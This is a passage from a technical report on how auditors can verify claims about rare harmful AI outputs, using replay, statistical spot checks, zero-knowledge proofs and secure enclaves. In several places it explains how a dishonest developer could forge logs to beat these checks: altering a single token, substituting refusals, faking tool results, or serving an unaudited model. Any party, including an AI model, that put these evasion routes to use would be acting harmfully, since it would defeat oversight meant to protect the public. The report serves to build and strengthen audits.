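Replaying an output with the same seed often gives different text, even when everyone is honest. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

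A graphics processor (GPU) performs huge numbers of such additions for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers. Each user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. In the paper's test, a large Qwen model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choices switched off, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

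*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also change the responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

When an auditor replays outputs to check a low-probability claim, a harmful reply that depended on one unlikely token may disappear because of rounding differences. A developer that has falsified a record can also blame the resulting mismatch on rounding.

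One solution is to make the servers deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. The fix works only if the replay uses the same kind of hardware and the same software version.

The slowdown from deterministic serving has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in load alone altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems on SGLang, a widely used serving program. Its system keeps most of the fast routines but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into SGLang and a rival program.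 Outputs sampled with a recorded seed replayed bit for bit on models of up to 70 billion parameters. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a different method, which generates tokens in the usual way, checks them afterwards, and rolls back any that do not match.

Developers have their own reasons to want deterministic calculation, which makes training more stable and faults easier to find. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has built deterministic routines for both training and serving, with minimal loss of speed. A leading developer that calls replay impractical would now have to explain how DeepSeek was able to build these routines.

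Differences between GPU types are harder to remove. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware, but only for a model's linear layers, which are one part of the calculation. The sampler log should therefore record the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the software version. *EigenAI* (2026) treats the hardware as one of five inputs that determine an output, along with the model, prompt, seed and sampling settings. An auditor with all five can re-run an output and check whether it matches the recorded text exactly.

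### Replay with a tolerance

Where exact replay isn't available, an auditor can measure how far a record departs from what the model should have produced. Karvonen and colleagues call their version Token-DiFR. The auditor runs the model once on the logged prompt and reply to get the logits for every position, then adds the random numbers generated from the logged seed. If the logged token has the highest total at a position, the score there is zero. Otherwise, the score is the highest total minus the logged token's total. In the example above, if the log recorded "Yes" where the seed gives "No", the score would be 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6.

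In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the auditor's re-run, so a high average mismatch score over many tokens suggests that something is wrong. A provider that uses the wrong model settings can't easily avoid a high score, because the seed leaves it almost no choice of tokens.

The other main approach compares numbers from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a compact code for the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, once every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes those values and checks that they are close enough to the saved ones. Rounding affects the largest values least, so the comparison works across different GPUs. A similar method from Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal values with a random projection.

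| Method | What the developer logs | What the auditor compares | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic serving | Prompt, seed, settings, hardware, software version and tokens | Whether the tokens are identical | 1,000 identical answers in 1,000 runs |
| Token-DiFR | Prompt, seed, settings and tokens | The winner's lead over the logged token | Detects weights cut to 4-bit precision within 300 tokens, and a wrong seed within 100 to 500 |
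| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, plus the text | The 128 largest values in the final layer | No errors in tests with swapped models, altered prompts and lower precision |
| Activation-DiFR | A few compressed internal values, plus the text | The distance between logged and recomputed values | Detects 4-bit weights within 2 tokens |

Subtle changes are harder to detect. In tests that mixed two types of GPU, Token-DiFR could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model, even with 10,000 tokens. Ong and colleagues say their method may miss small changes to the prompt or a little extra training.

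These results mostly concern a provider that cuts corners on every reply. The methods based on internal values offer no protection against a developer that wants to hide, say, three harmful outputs. The developer can write a refusal, run it through the genuine model, and log the resulting internal values. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, these values show that the model *could* have processed the text, but not that the sampler chose it.

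Checking how probable the text is would mislead auditors if the developer had replaced a harmful reply with a refusal. The refusal is much more probable than the harmful reply, so it would look more authentic.

Token-DiFR does better because it uses the seed. With its score, an auditor can almost always detect a 100-token reply that the developer has redrawn in full with another seed. On the same Qwen model, replies of that length with the wrong seed scored higher than honest ones in 99.99% of comparisons. For ten-token replies, about the length of a short refusal, the figure was 87%.

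A careful forger could leave even less evidence. They know the seed, so they can change only the token at which the reply turned harmful and then let the sampler continue with the correct random numbers. The forged record then differs from a true replay at a single token. If the model was nearly certain to refuse, the true token's lead over the forged one will average about 1 at a temperature of 1. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, rounding alone produced a lead of more than 1.9 for about one token in 10,000. A log of 30 million replies with 500 tokens each would contain around 1.5 million such tokens, and the auditor could not pick out three forged ones among them. The auditor needs exact replay to catch this kind of forgery.

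### What random spot checks miss

Even with exact replay, an auditor can catch a false record only by replaying that record. If the auditor replays 3,000 records chosen at random and all of them match, the rule for clean runs puts the share of false records below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In a log of 30 million, up to 30,000 records could still be false. If each of those hid a harmful output, the true rate would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate.

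The developer may need to falsify only one record to support its claim, because a single harmful output among 30 million raises the upper confidence bound from one in ten million to about 1.6 in ten million. A sample of 3,000 records has a one in 10,000 chance of including the false one. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to replay 28.5 million records.

Published spot-check schemes look much stronger than this because they assume a different kind of cheating. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 3,000 audited queries are enough even if the test detects only 1% of dishonest replies. The calculation assumes the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, which is reasonable for a company that wants to save money by using a cheaper model. If the provider cheated on one request in ten million, the same test would need three billion queries.

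*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that spot checks also deter cheating, because the provider cannot know which parts the client will check and a single detection destroys trust permanently. But if three records in 30 million are false, 3,000 checks have only about a one in 3,300 chance of detecting any of them. To deter a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, the loss from being caught would therefore have to be at least 3,300 times the gain from cheating. A company that stood to gain $10 million from a passed audit would have to face a loss of $33 billion if caught.

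Spot checks are still worth doing because, at the API prices used earlier, running 3,000 records of 1,500 tokens through a model once would cost less than $25. They would reveal whether the developer had tested a different model, left a filter on, or used the wrong sampling settings throughout. Developers can make such mistakes without being dishonest. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's serving system that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and caused errors such as stray Thai characters in English answers.

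The auditor can also choose which records to replay by topic. If one prompt in a thousand concerns chemistry, a log of 30 million has about 30,000 chemistry records, and the auditor could replay all of them. This would catch any forged reply to a question about nerve agents, provided that the developer committed to the log before learning which topic would be checked. It would miss a harmful reply to a prompt that looked harmless.

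### Checking every record

Instead of sampling the log, auditors can check all of it. If the developer left a harmful reply in the log but graded it as safe, a second grader that reads every reply can find it. If the developer rewrote the reply to make it harmless, re-grading will not help, and only a replay of that record will show the change. If the developer deleted the record, the gap in the numbering will show it.

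Re-grading every reply is affordable, since by the earlier estimate it costs less than half as much as producing them. A grader from a different company would be less likely to miss the same problems as the first grader.

Generating text is slow because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next. When replaying existing text, the model can process all the tokens at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as efficient. The auditor's model reads the same tokens as the grader, so at the same prices, replaying 30 million records would cost as much as re-grading them, between $2,250 and $225,000. A model that reasons before it answers costs more to check, because the log and the replay must also include its hidden reasoning.

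A full replay is most useful if it is exact. Until recently, a fast single pass would not have given exactly the same numbers as the original token-by-token generation. Xin and colleagues fed finished outputs back through the model in one pass and, for the models they tested, the probability of every token matched the original bit for bit. With such a system, a developer could offer a complete check of 30 million records that would reveal even a single altered token. Nobody has yet published a test on that scale. A hardware fault somewhere in 15 billion tokens could raise a false alarm, but the auditor could run the affected records again.

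Some services use methods that complicate the log, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested this case, but they propose that the server record, for each token, whether the large model accepted the draft, replaced it, or added a token of its own.

Replay has a more basic limit for agent sessions. A model that browses the web or runs commands receives text from outside, which the replay has to take from the log. The replay can confirm that the model would have responded this way to the logged results, but not that the results were real. A developer could hide a successful break-in by changing the other computer's reply to "access denied" and letting the model continue from there. Every token the model wrote would then replay correctly. The auditor would need network logs to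 detect the change.

For live traffic, the developer cannot fix the prompts in advance because users haven't written them yet. It could instead commit to a secret master seed each morning, derive each reply's seed from the master seed and the record number, and reveal the master seed to the auditor after closing the day's log. This would stop the developer from secretly resampling a bad reply.

### Who runs the replay

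All these methods require the weights. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods let a company check its own traffic, or let anyone check an open model, but do not let outsiders check a model whose weights are secret. For a secret model, someone with access to the weights has to run the replay for the auditor.

The simplest choice of operator is the developer's own staff, but their report is weak evidence if the auditor suspects the developer. A dishonest operator could skip the calculation and report that every record matches. Adding altered records may not expose this, because an operator with the original log could compare the records against it and report the altered ones as mismatches without running the model.

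The auditor therefore needs control of the machine, but not possession of the weights. The auditor could work at the developer's site on a computer with no network connection, install replay software that both sides have inspected, and confirm that the weights match the published commitment. The weights would stay on site, and the software would report only which records failed, so the auditor would not have to read users' conversations. A government institute that already handles secret material could do the same on its own premises if the developer agreed to send the weights there.

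Both arrangements depend on people whom the developer and the public trust. Jin and colleagues replace the trusted operator with a secure enclave on the provider's side, which replays a few layers of the model at a time and reports to the client only whether the results match. The check tolerates small rounding errors, but they found that with bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the tolerance had to be wide enough for an attacker to exploit. A developer could also avoid replay by supplying a mathematical proof that the committed model produced the output.

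## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for the trusted operator used in a replay. The developer can run the model on its own and attach a proof that it reported the result correctly. The auditor can check the proof without the weights, and learns nothing about them except that the reported result is correct.

### Proving a fact without revealing it

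Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which one is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. She is always right if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of getting 20 answers in a row right is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

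Proofs about computer programs also rely on questions that the prover cannot predict. Here the developer is the prover, and the questions are about the numbers inside its model.

### How a developer proves one output

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then writes the forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into scores for the next token, as a long list of equations between whole numbers. Most of the forward pass is multiplication and addition, which can be written directly as equations. For other operations, such as exponentials, the proof system has a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

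The arithmetic wraps around to zero at a large prime number, like a clock at twelve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose prime is about 2.1 billion. Wrapping around could make a false equation look true, so the system also has to limit the size of every intermediate value.

An auditor can use random numbers to check the equations with little computation. Suppose a developer multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. To check the product without redoing the multiplication, the auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the reported product by them, which gives 239 and 553. Multiplying the second original matrix by the same numbers gives 65 and 87, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 239 and 543. The results differ, so the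 reported product is wrong. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the multiplication.

Proof systems apply related checks to numbers the developer has committed to, so the auditor never needs the matrices. The developer derives the random questions by hashing its own commitments, so anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the developer. Solberg calculates that a false statement has at most about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing any round of Sable's questions.

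### From one output to a count

To prove a result for a whole test set, the developer commits to the weights, the numbered list of prompts and the grader, and takes its seeds from a public source. For each prompt it proves that the committed model produced a particular reply and that the committed grader gave that reply a particular verdict. A last proof adds up the verdicts and shows that every prompt on the list appears exactly once:

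K = G(M(x₁, s₁)) + G(M(x₂, s₂)) + … + G(M(x_N, s_N))

Here M is the model, x a prompt, s a seed, and G the grader, which returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If K is 0 and N is 30 million, the auditor can apply the rule for clean runs. Nobody outside the company has to read users' conversations or instructions for making a nerve agent.

The auditor would still have 30 million proofs to check. In principle the developer can compress them by proving that it ran the checking program on each one and that all passed. Solberg has built only the first component of this step for Sable.

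| Part of the claim | What the proof establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of weights produced every reply | Whether users get those weights |
| Reference distribution | The list of prompts did not change | Whether the prompts resemble real use |
| Event | Nothing | Whether the definition is sensible |
| Grader | The committed grader gave these verdicts | Whether the verdicts are right |
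| Sampling procedure | The replies follow from the seeds, if the system covers sampling | Whether the developer ran other test sets and hid them |
| Counts | The totals are correct | Nothing, for this list |
| Estimator | The arithmetic is correct | Whether its assumptions hold |

A proof could be valid even if the developer had chosen 30 million harmless test prompts, such as requests for recipes. To reduce this problem, the developer could commit to its log of real conversations and prove that it used a public random value to select the test prompts from that log. The auditor would then only have to ask whether the log was complete. Related proofs about data already exist for smaller models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKAudit, the system from the 2024 paper *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*.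 ZKAudit lets a developer prove how it trained a model, or that its training data has some property, such as containing no copyrighted works from a list. It works on image classifiers and recommendation systems.

An auditor can test a committed grader by sending it harmful examples that the developer has not seen and asking for proofs of its verdicts. The proofs prevent the developer from swapping in a stricter grader for the test, but realistic examples are still hard to find.

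A developer could commit to one model and serve users another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this problem the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently during tests than on the road. They suggest closing the gap with hardware attestation, signed logs of which model the servers load, or a running fingerprint of every input and output served. An auditor could also collect replies as an ordinary customer and only afterwards ask for proofs that they came from the committed weights, although a company that swapped models very rarely would probably escape detection. Gong, Liu and Li found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that even a valid proof does not necessarily mean that a model of the declared size did the computation.

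### Faster proofs for larger models

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for models with billions of parameters. In tests reported by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), it took 388 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The proof was only 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to check. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights.

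*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) focused on a small model, GPT-2, and took about 22 seconds to produce a proof on an ordinary processor, according to Solberg. ZKTorch, also from 2025, automatically converts many kinds of model into provable form, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it takes 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still judged proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters to be computationally prohibitive and recommended secure hardware instead.

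That judgement was out of date by November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company and its academic partners tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 MB. At that speed, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, whereas proving that many on Maverick previously took 14.3 hours, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

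Sable, which appeared the same month, proves a 4,096-token sequence on Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Its proof is 134.8 MiB, more than 700 times the size of zkLLM's for the smaller Llama model.

### Thirty million proofs

The table multiplies each system's proving time by the 30 million clean outputs that direct counting requires.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time per proof | Machine-years for 30 million outputs |
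|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | One token | 2,646 s | 1.3 million, at 500 tokens per output |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | One pass through the model | 803 s | 760, at one pass per output |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 88 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | A 1,024-token window | 9.3 s | 9 |

A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could finish nine machine-years of work in about eight hours. Assuming each GPU rents for $3 an hour, this would cost roughly $230,000. Proving the verdicts of a grader of the same size as well would double the time.

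But the figure of nine machine-years applies only to an optional FlashProve setting. Solberg explains that by default each proof covers a single token, the one the model scores highest after the given text. Proving a 500-token reply this way takes 500 proofs, which raises the total to about 4,400 machine-years. The optional setting checks every token of a stored reply at once, but it uses a looser standard than matching the model's top choice, which gives a forger room to change the one token at which a reply turned harmful.

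FlashProve doesn't check random sampling under either setting, which is a serious limitation for rare events. The experiment by Angell and colleagues showed that a model whose most likely answers are nearly all harmless can still give harmful ones when sampled repeatedly. A proof about the most likely answers would miss these harmful ones.

Sable does cover sampling from a fixed seed and the rule for when a reply ends, so its 88 machine-years, or about $1.9 million, are the better estimate for a low-probability claim about sampled replies. Proving sequences in batches of four lowers the total to 60 machine-years. For a model that reasons at length, a 16,384-token sequence takes 398 seconds to prove, which brings the total to 378 machine-years. Larger models would cost more.

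The auditor also has substantial work to do. Checking one FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so checking 30 million would take 20 years on one thread, or about a week on 1,000. The 30 million proofs would fill 560 terabytes with FlashProve and about 4,200 terabytes with Sable.

Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A run of 30 million would produce about 1,600 times that many. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but an auditor could replay the outputs of those models instead.

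FlashProve hides the weights, but each of its commitments covers only about 16 million requests. A run of 30 million needs two commitments, which take just 39 minutes each to make, and the auditor would need evidence that both contain the same weights. A developer with secret weights needs both FlashProve's secrecy at this scale and Sable's coverage of sampled replies, but no published system yet combines them.

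The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's guarantees. According to Pogorelec, the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The program that generates the zero-knowledge proofs has not been verified this way. A bug in it should not make a correct checker for those proofs accept a false result, but it could leak the model's weights.

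### A proof about a slightly different model

Companies normally serve models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of additions. FlashProve and Sable instead convert the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, and prove what that version does. On test passages, the top choice of Sable's version differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of passages and 9.4% on another.

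A proven rate of harmful replies therefore applies to the whole-number version. The original model's rate might be higher or lower. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this difference, because a conversion that barely affects exam scores could still change how often the model fails to refuse. Solberg measured the conversion's effect on general knowledge and maths tests, not on harmful replies.

The developer could serve the whole-number version to its users. In Solberg's tests, that version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single request, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for a batch of 32. But it was 2.7 times slower at processing prompts in the larger batch. A company might accept the slowdown for a high-risk product, though it would also have to accept some loss of quality.

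*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion. It records the ordinary model's calculations while the model serves users, and later proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within normal rounding error. Song has produced proofs for models with up to four billion parameters and tested parts of the method on a larger one.

### Proving less

The developer needs less computation if it proves only some of the outputs, only part of the calculation, or a statement that needs fewer outputs. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare several ways to make proofs faster by accepting less assurance. Their figure for the computation a full proof requires is for a 110-parameter model that predicts income.

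| Technique | What the auditor has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | About 100,000 times plain calculation |
| Proofs for one input in 1,000 | The cryptography, and the developer for the other 999 | 317 times plain calculation, on average |
| Secure enclave | The hardware's maker | 1.05 to 2.13 times plain calculation |
| Joint calculation by several parties on hidden data | That the parties do not collude | 30 seconds for one image, in one system |

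They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits of a single output, and that sampling or secure hardware is better for a steady stream of outputs. The first row makes proofs look worse than they are for large models, because a tiny model takes almost no time to run but its proof still requires a large fixed amount of computation. Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times.

With FlashProve, proving a random 3,000 of the 30 million outputs would take about eight GPU-hours. That would expose a developer that had used the wrong model throughout, but, as with replay, it would almost certainly miss three altered records. A sparse sample may even contain no inputs. In the comparison by Scaramuzza and colleagues, proving one input in 1,000 for one small model apparently used fewer computing resources than running the model without proofs, presumably because the draw from 300 inputs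 selected none.

Sampling *within* each output has a similar weakness. Song's default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the tokens. A developer that faked half the work would pass 105 random checks with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of passing would be less than one in a trillion. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a developer did not secretly run a cheaper model, but no evidence that it left every token in a harmful reply unchanged. Song explicitly excludes detecting such small changes from the system's goals. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many checks and still allows 49 altered tokens in a 500-token reply.

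*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster method that checks randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. But each check reveals the weights along its path, so a developer that keeps its weights secret could not allow millions of checks.

FlashProve is better suited to proving only the grading step. A grader that answers "yes" or "no" with its top-scoring token needs only one proof per output under the default setting, and no random sampling. With a grader the size of Maverick, proving 30 million verdicts would take nine machine-years, provided that each exchange and the grader's instructions fit into 1,024 tokens. A smaller grader would take less time. The auditor would then know that the committed grader had passed every reply in the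 log, without having read any of them. But the proof would not show that the model wrote those replies. A developer could replace three harmful replies with refusals before grading and still get a valid proof, so this method needs a full replay alongside it. If the auditor is allowed to read the log, running a second grader takes less computation and also tests the first grader's accuracy.

Importance sampling would reduce proving time the most. Suppose a developer draws 500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from a sampling model that often misbehaves. The developer has to prove that this model wrote all 500,000 outputs and that the grader gave each verdict, because otherwise it could drop harmful ones. It has to prove the target model's token probabilities only for the harmful outputs, because the others add nothing to the estimate. If 40% are harmful, the total is 1.2 million proofs. At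 FlashProve's speed, these would take about four machine-months, compared with 18 machine-years to prove the generation and grading of 30 million outputs.

FlashProve would first have to cover random sampling, since a developer could otherwise redraw outputs until the estimate was low. Even then, the proof wouldn't correct weaknesses in the estimation method, which can miss a kind of harmful output that the sampling model rarely produces or a dangerous prompt that isn't among the 1,000.

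Converting the model to whole numbers causes a further problem, because small differences in each token's probability multiply over a long reply. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version gave each correct token about 8% less probability, on average, than the original model did. Over 200 tokens, that gap compounds to a factor of about eight million. The estimate could still be right for the whole-number version, since a model can spread the same total probability over many wordings. But an auditor could not check the proven probability of a harmful reply against the probability the original model gives it.

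## Evaluations inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. It can run the developer's ordinary model and sampler at close to normal speed, which avoids the conversion to whole numbers. The developer can load its weights there and the auditor can load secret test prompts, and neither sees the other's material. However, both have to trust the company that made the chip.

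### Isolation and attestation

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how the hardware works. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The maker also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator looking at the memory should see only scrambled data.

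An auditor needs an attestation to confirm which program is running inside an enclave, because encryption alone does not show this. The attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code and data the enclave has loaded. As the machine starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the processor signs the full set of fingerprints.

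The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that the statement contains a random number it just sent, to make sure nobody is reusing an old one. Then it compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. To know what the fingerprints should be, the auditor (or someone it trusts) has to build the same software from public source code and get an identical copy. Without that step, the attestation proves only that the enclave is running some fixed program. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts its prompts with a public key from the statement, so that only this enclave can read them.

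### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit procedure built on these features. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. An enclave then starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation and upload their encrypted files. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, so neither side's code can interfere with the rest, and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model and the tests, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

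After the audit, the procedure has the developer serve users from another enclave, which compares the fingerprint of the model's weights with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each user receives a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply. A user who got instructions for making a nerve agent could show a regulator that the instructions came from the audited model, and even one such reply would be unusually good evidence against a claim that they are very rare.

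The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters, and reduced its weights to 4-bit precision to save memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave, four processor cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
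|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, though it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. A token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processor cores outside an enclave. At the prototype's speed, 30 million outputs of 500 tokens would take one machine about 258 years and cost $870,000.

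Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have a compressed model audited and deploy the full model, with an attestation that the compressed model derives from the full one. The two models gave similar numbers of toxic replies, 12 in 500 for the compressed model and 13 for the full one. But 500 replies are too few to show whether compression changes a rate of one in ten million, so the audit would have to use the version that serves users.

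### From GPT-2 to Gemini

According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, two organisations first tried a GPU enclave for an AI evaluation in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran the pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running an agreed computation on files that their owners do not want to share. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

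GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test code using dummy versions of both, and each side reviewed and approved the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to load the files, run the test and return the result. The participants found that people's time was the bottleneck and that the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide.

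In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Trask and colleagues do not give its size, but it ran on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the MLCommons consortium. The prompts covered topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, according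 to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies to its prompts. *Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, so the pilot provides evidence that the method works in practice but none about how Gemini behaves.

Each side also had code it wanted to hide, which made it hard for the other to be sure that the code would not copy secrets out of the enclave. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as matrix addition.

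The Gemini pilot fell short of this standard. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because the code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to rely partly on Google for assurance that Google could not see its prompts.

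In the pilot, one company made the model, wrote the code that served it, owned the cloud and verified the attestation. This matters more for a low-probability claim, where the auditor needs to know that the result is genuine as well as that the prompts stayed secret. The verifier is easy to change. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google's cloud customers can now have Intel verify the attestation instead.

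### What current hardware can do

Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves were limited to a single GPU. NVIDIA now offers a mode that protects eight H100 or H200 GPUs together, but it doesn't encrypt the links between them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt those links. Eight Blackwell B200s together have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. For larger models, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system that protects 72 GPUs as a single unit.

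Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% on well-configured B200s, but 30–40% with unadapted standard software. Yin and Wang (2026) found losses of 13–27% on two other Blackwell systems and traced them mainly to traffic between the processor and the GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that ordinary mode handled 11.5–21% more work than protected mode on the type of machine Google used for the Gemini pilot. The first two teams work for companies that sell confidential computing. None of these studies tested whether the protection holds.

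Large companies already use this hardware to keep users' data private. Lugani and Narjala describe how Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's cloud, with enclaves on Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs. Governments are at an earlier stage. Singapore has its pilot, and in March the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on evaluations that keep models, data or tests confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

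### An enclave run of 30 million outputs

Nobody has yet used an enclave to test a claim of one in ten million, but the existing parts suggest how it could work.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the event, the number of outputs and the sampling settings. They review the software, start the enclave and check its attestation.
2. The developer uploads the weights, and the auditor uploads the prompts and the grader. The enclave records a fingerprint of each file.
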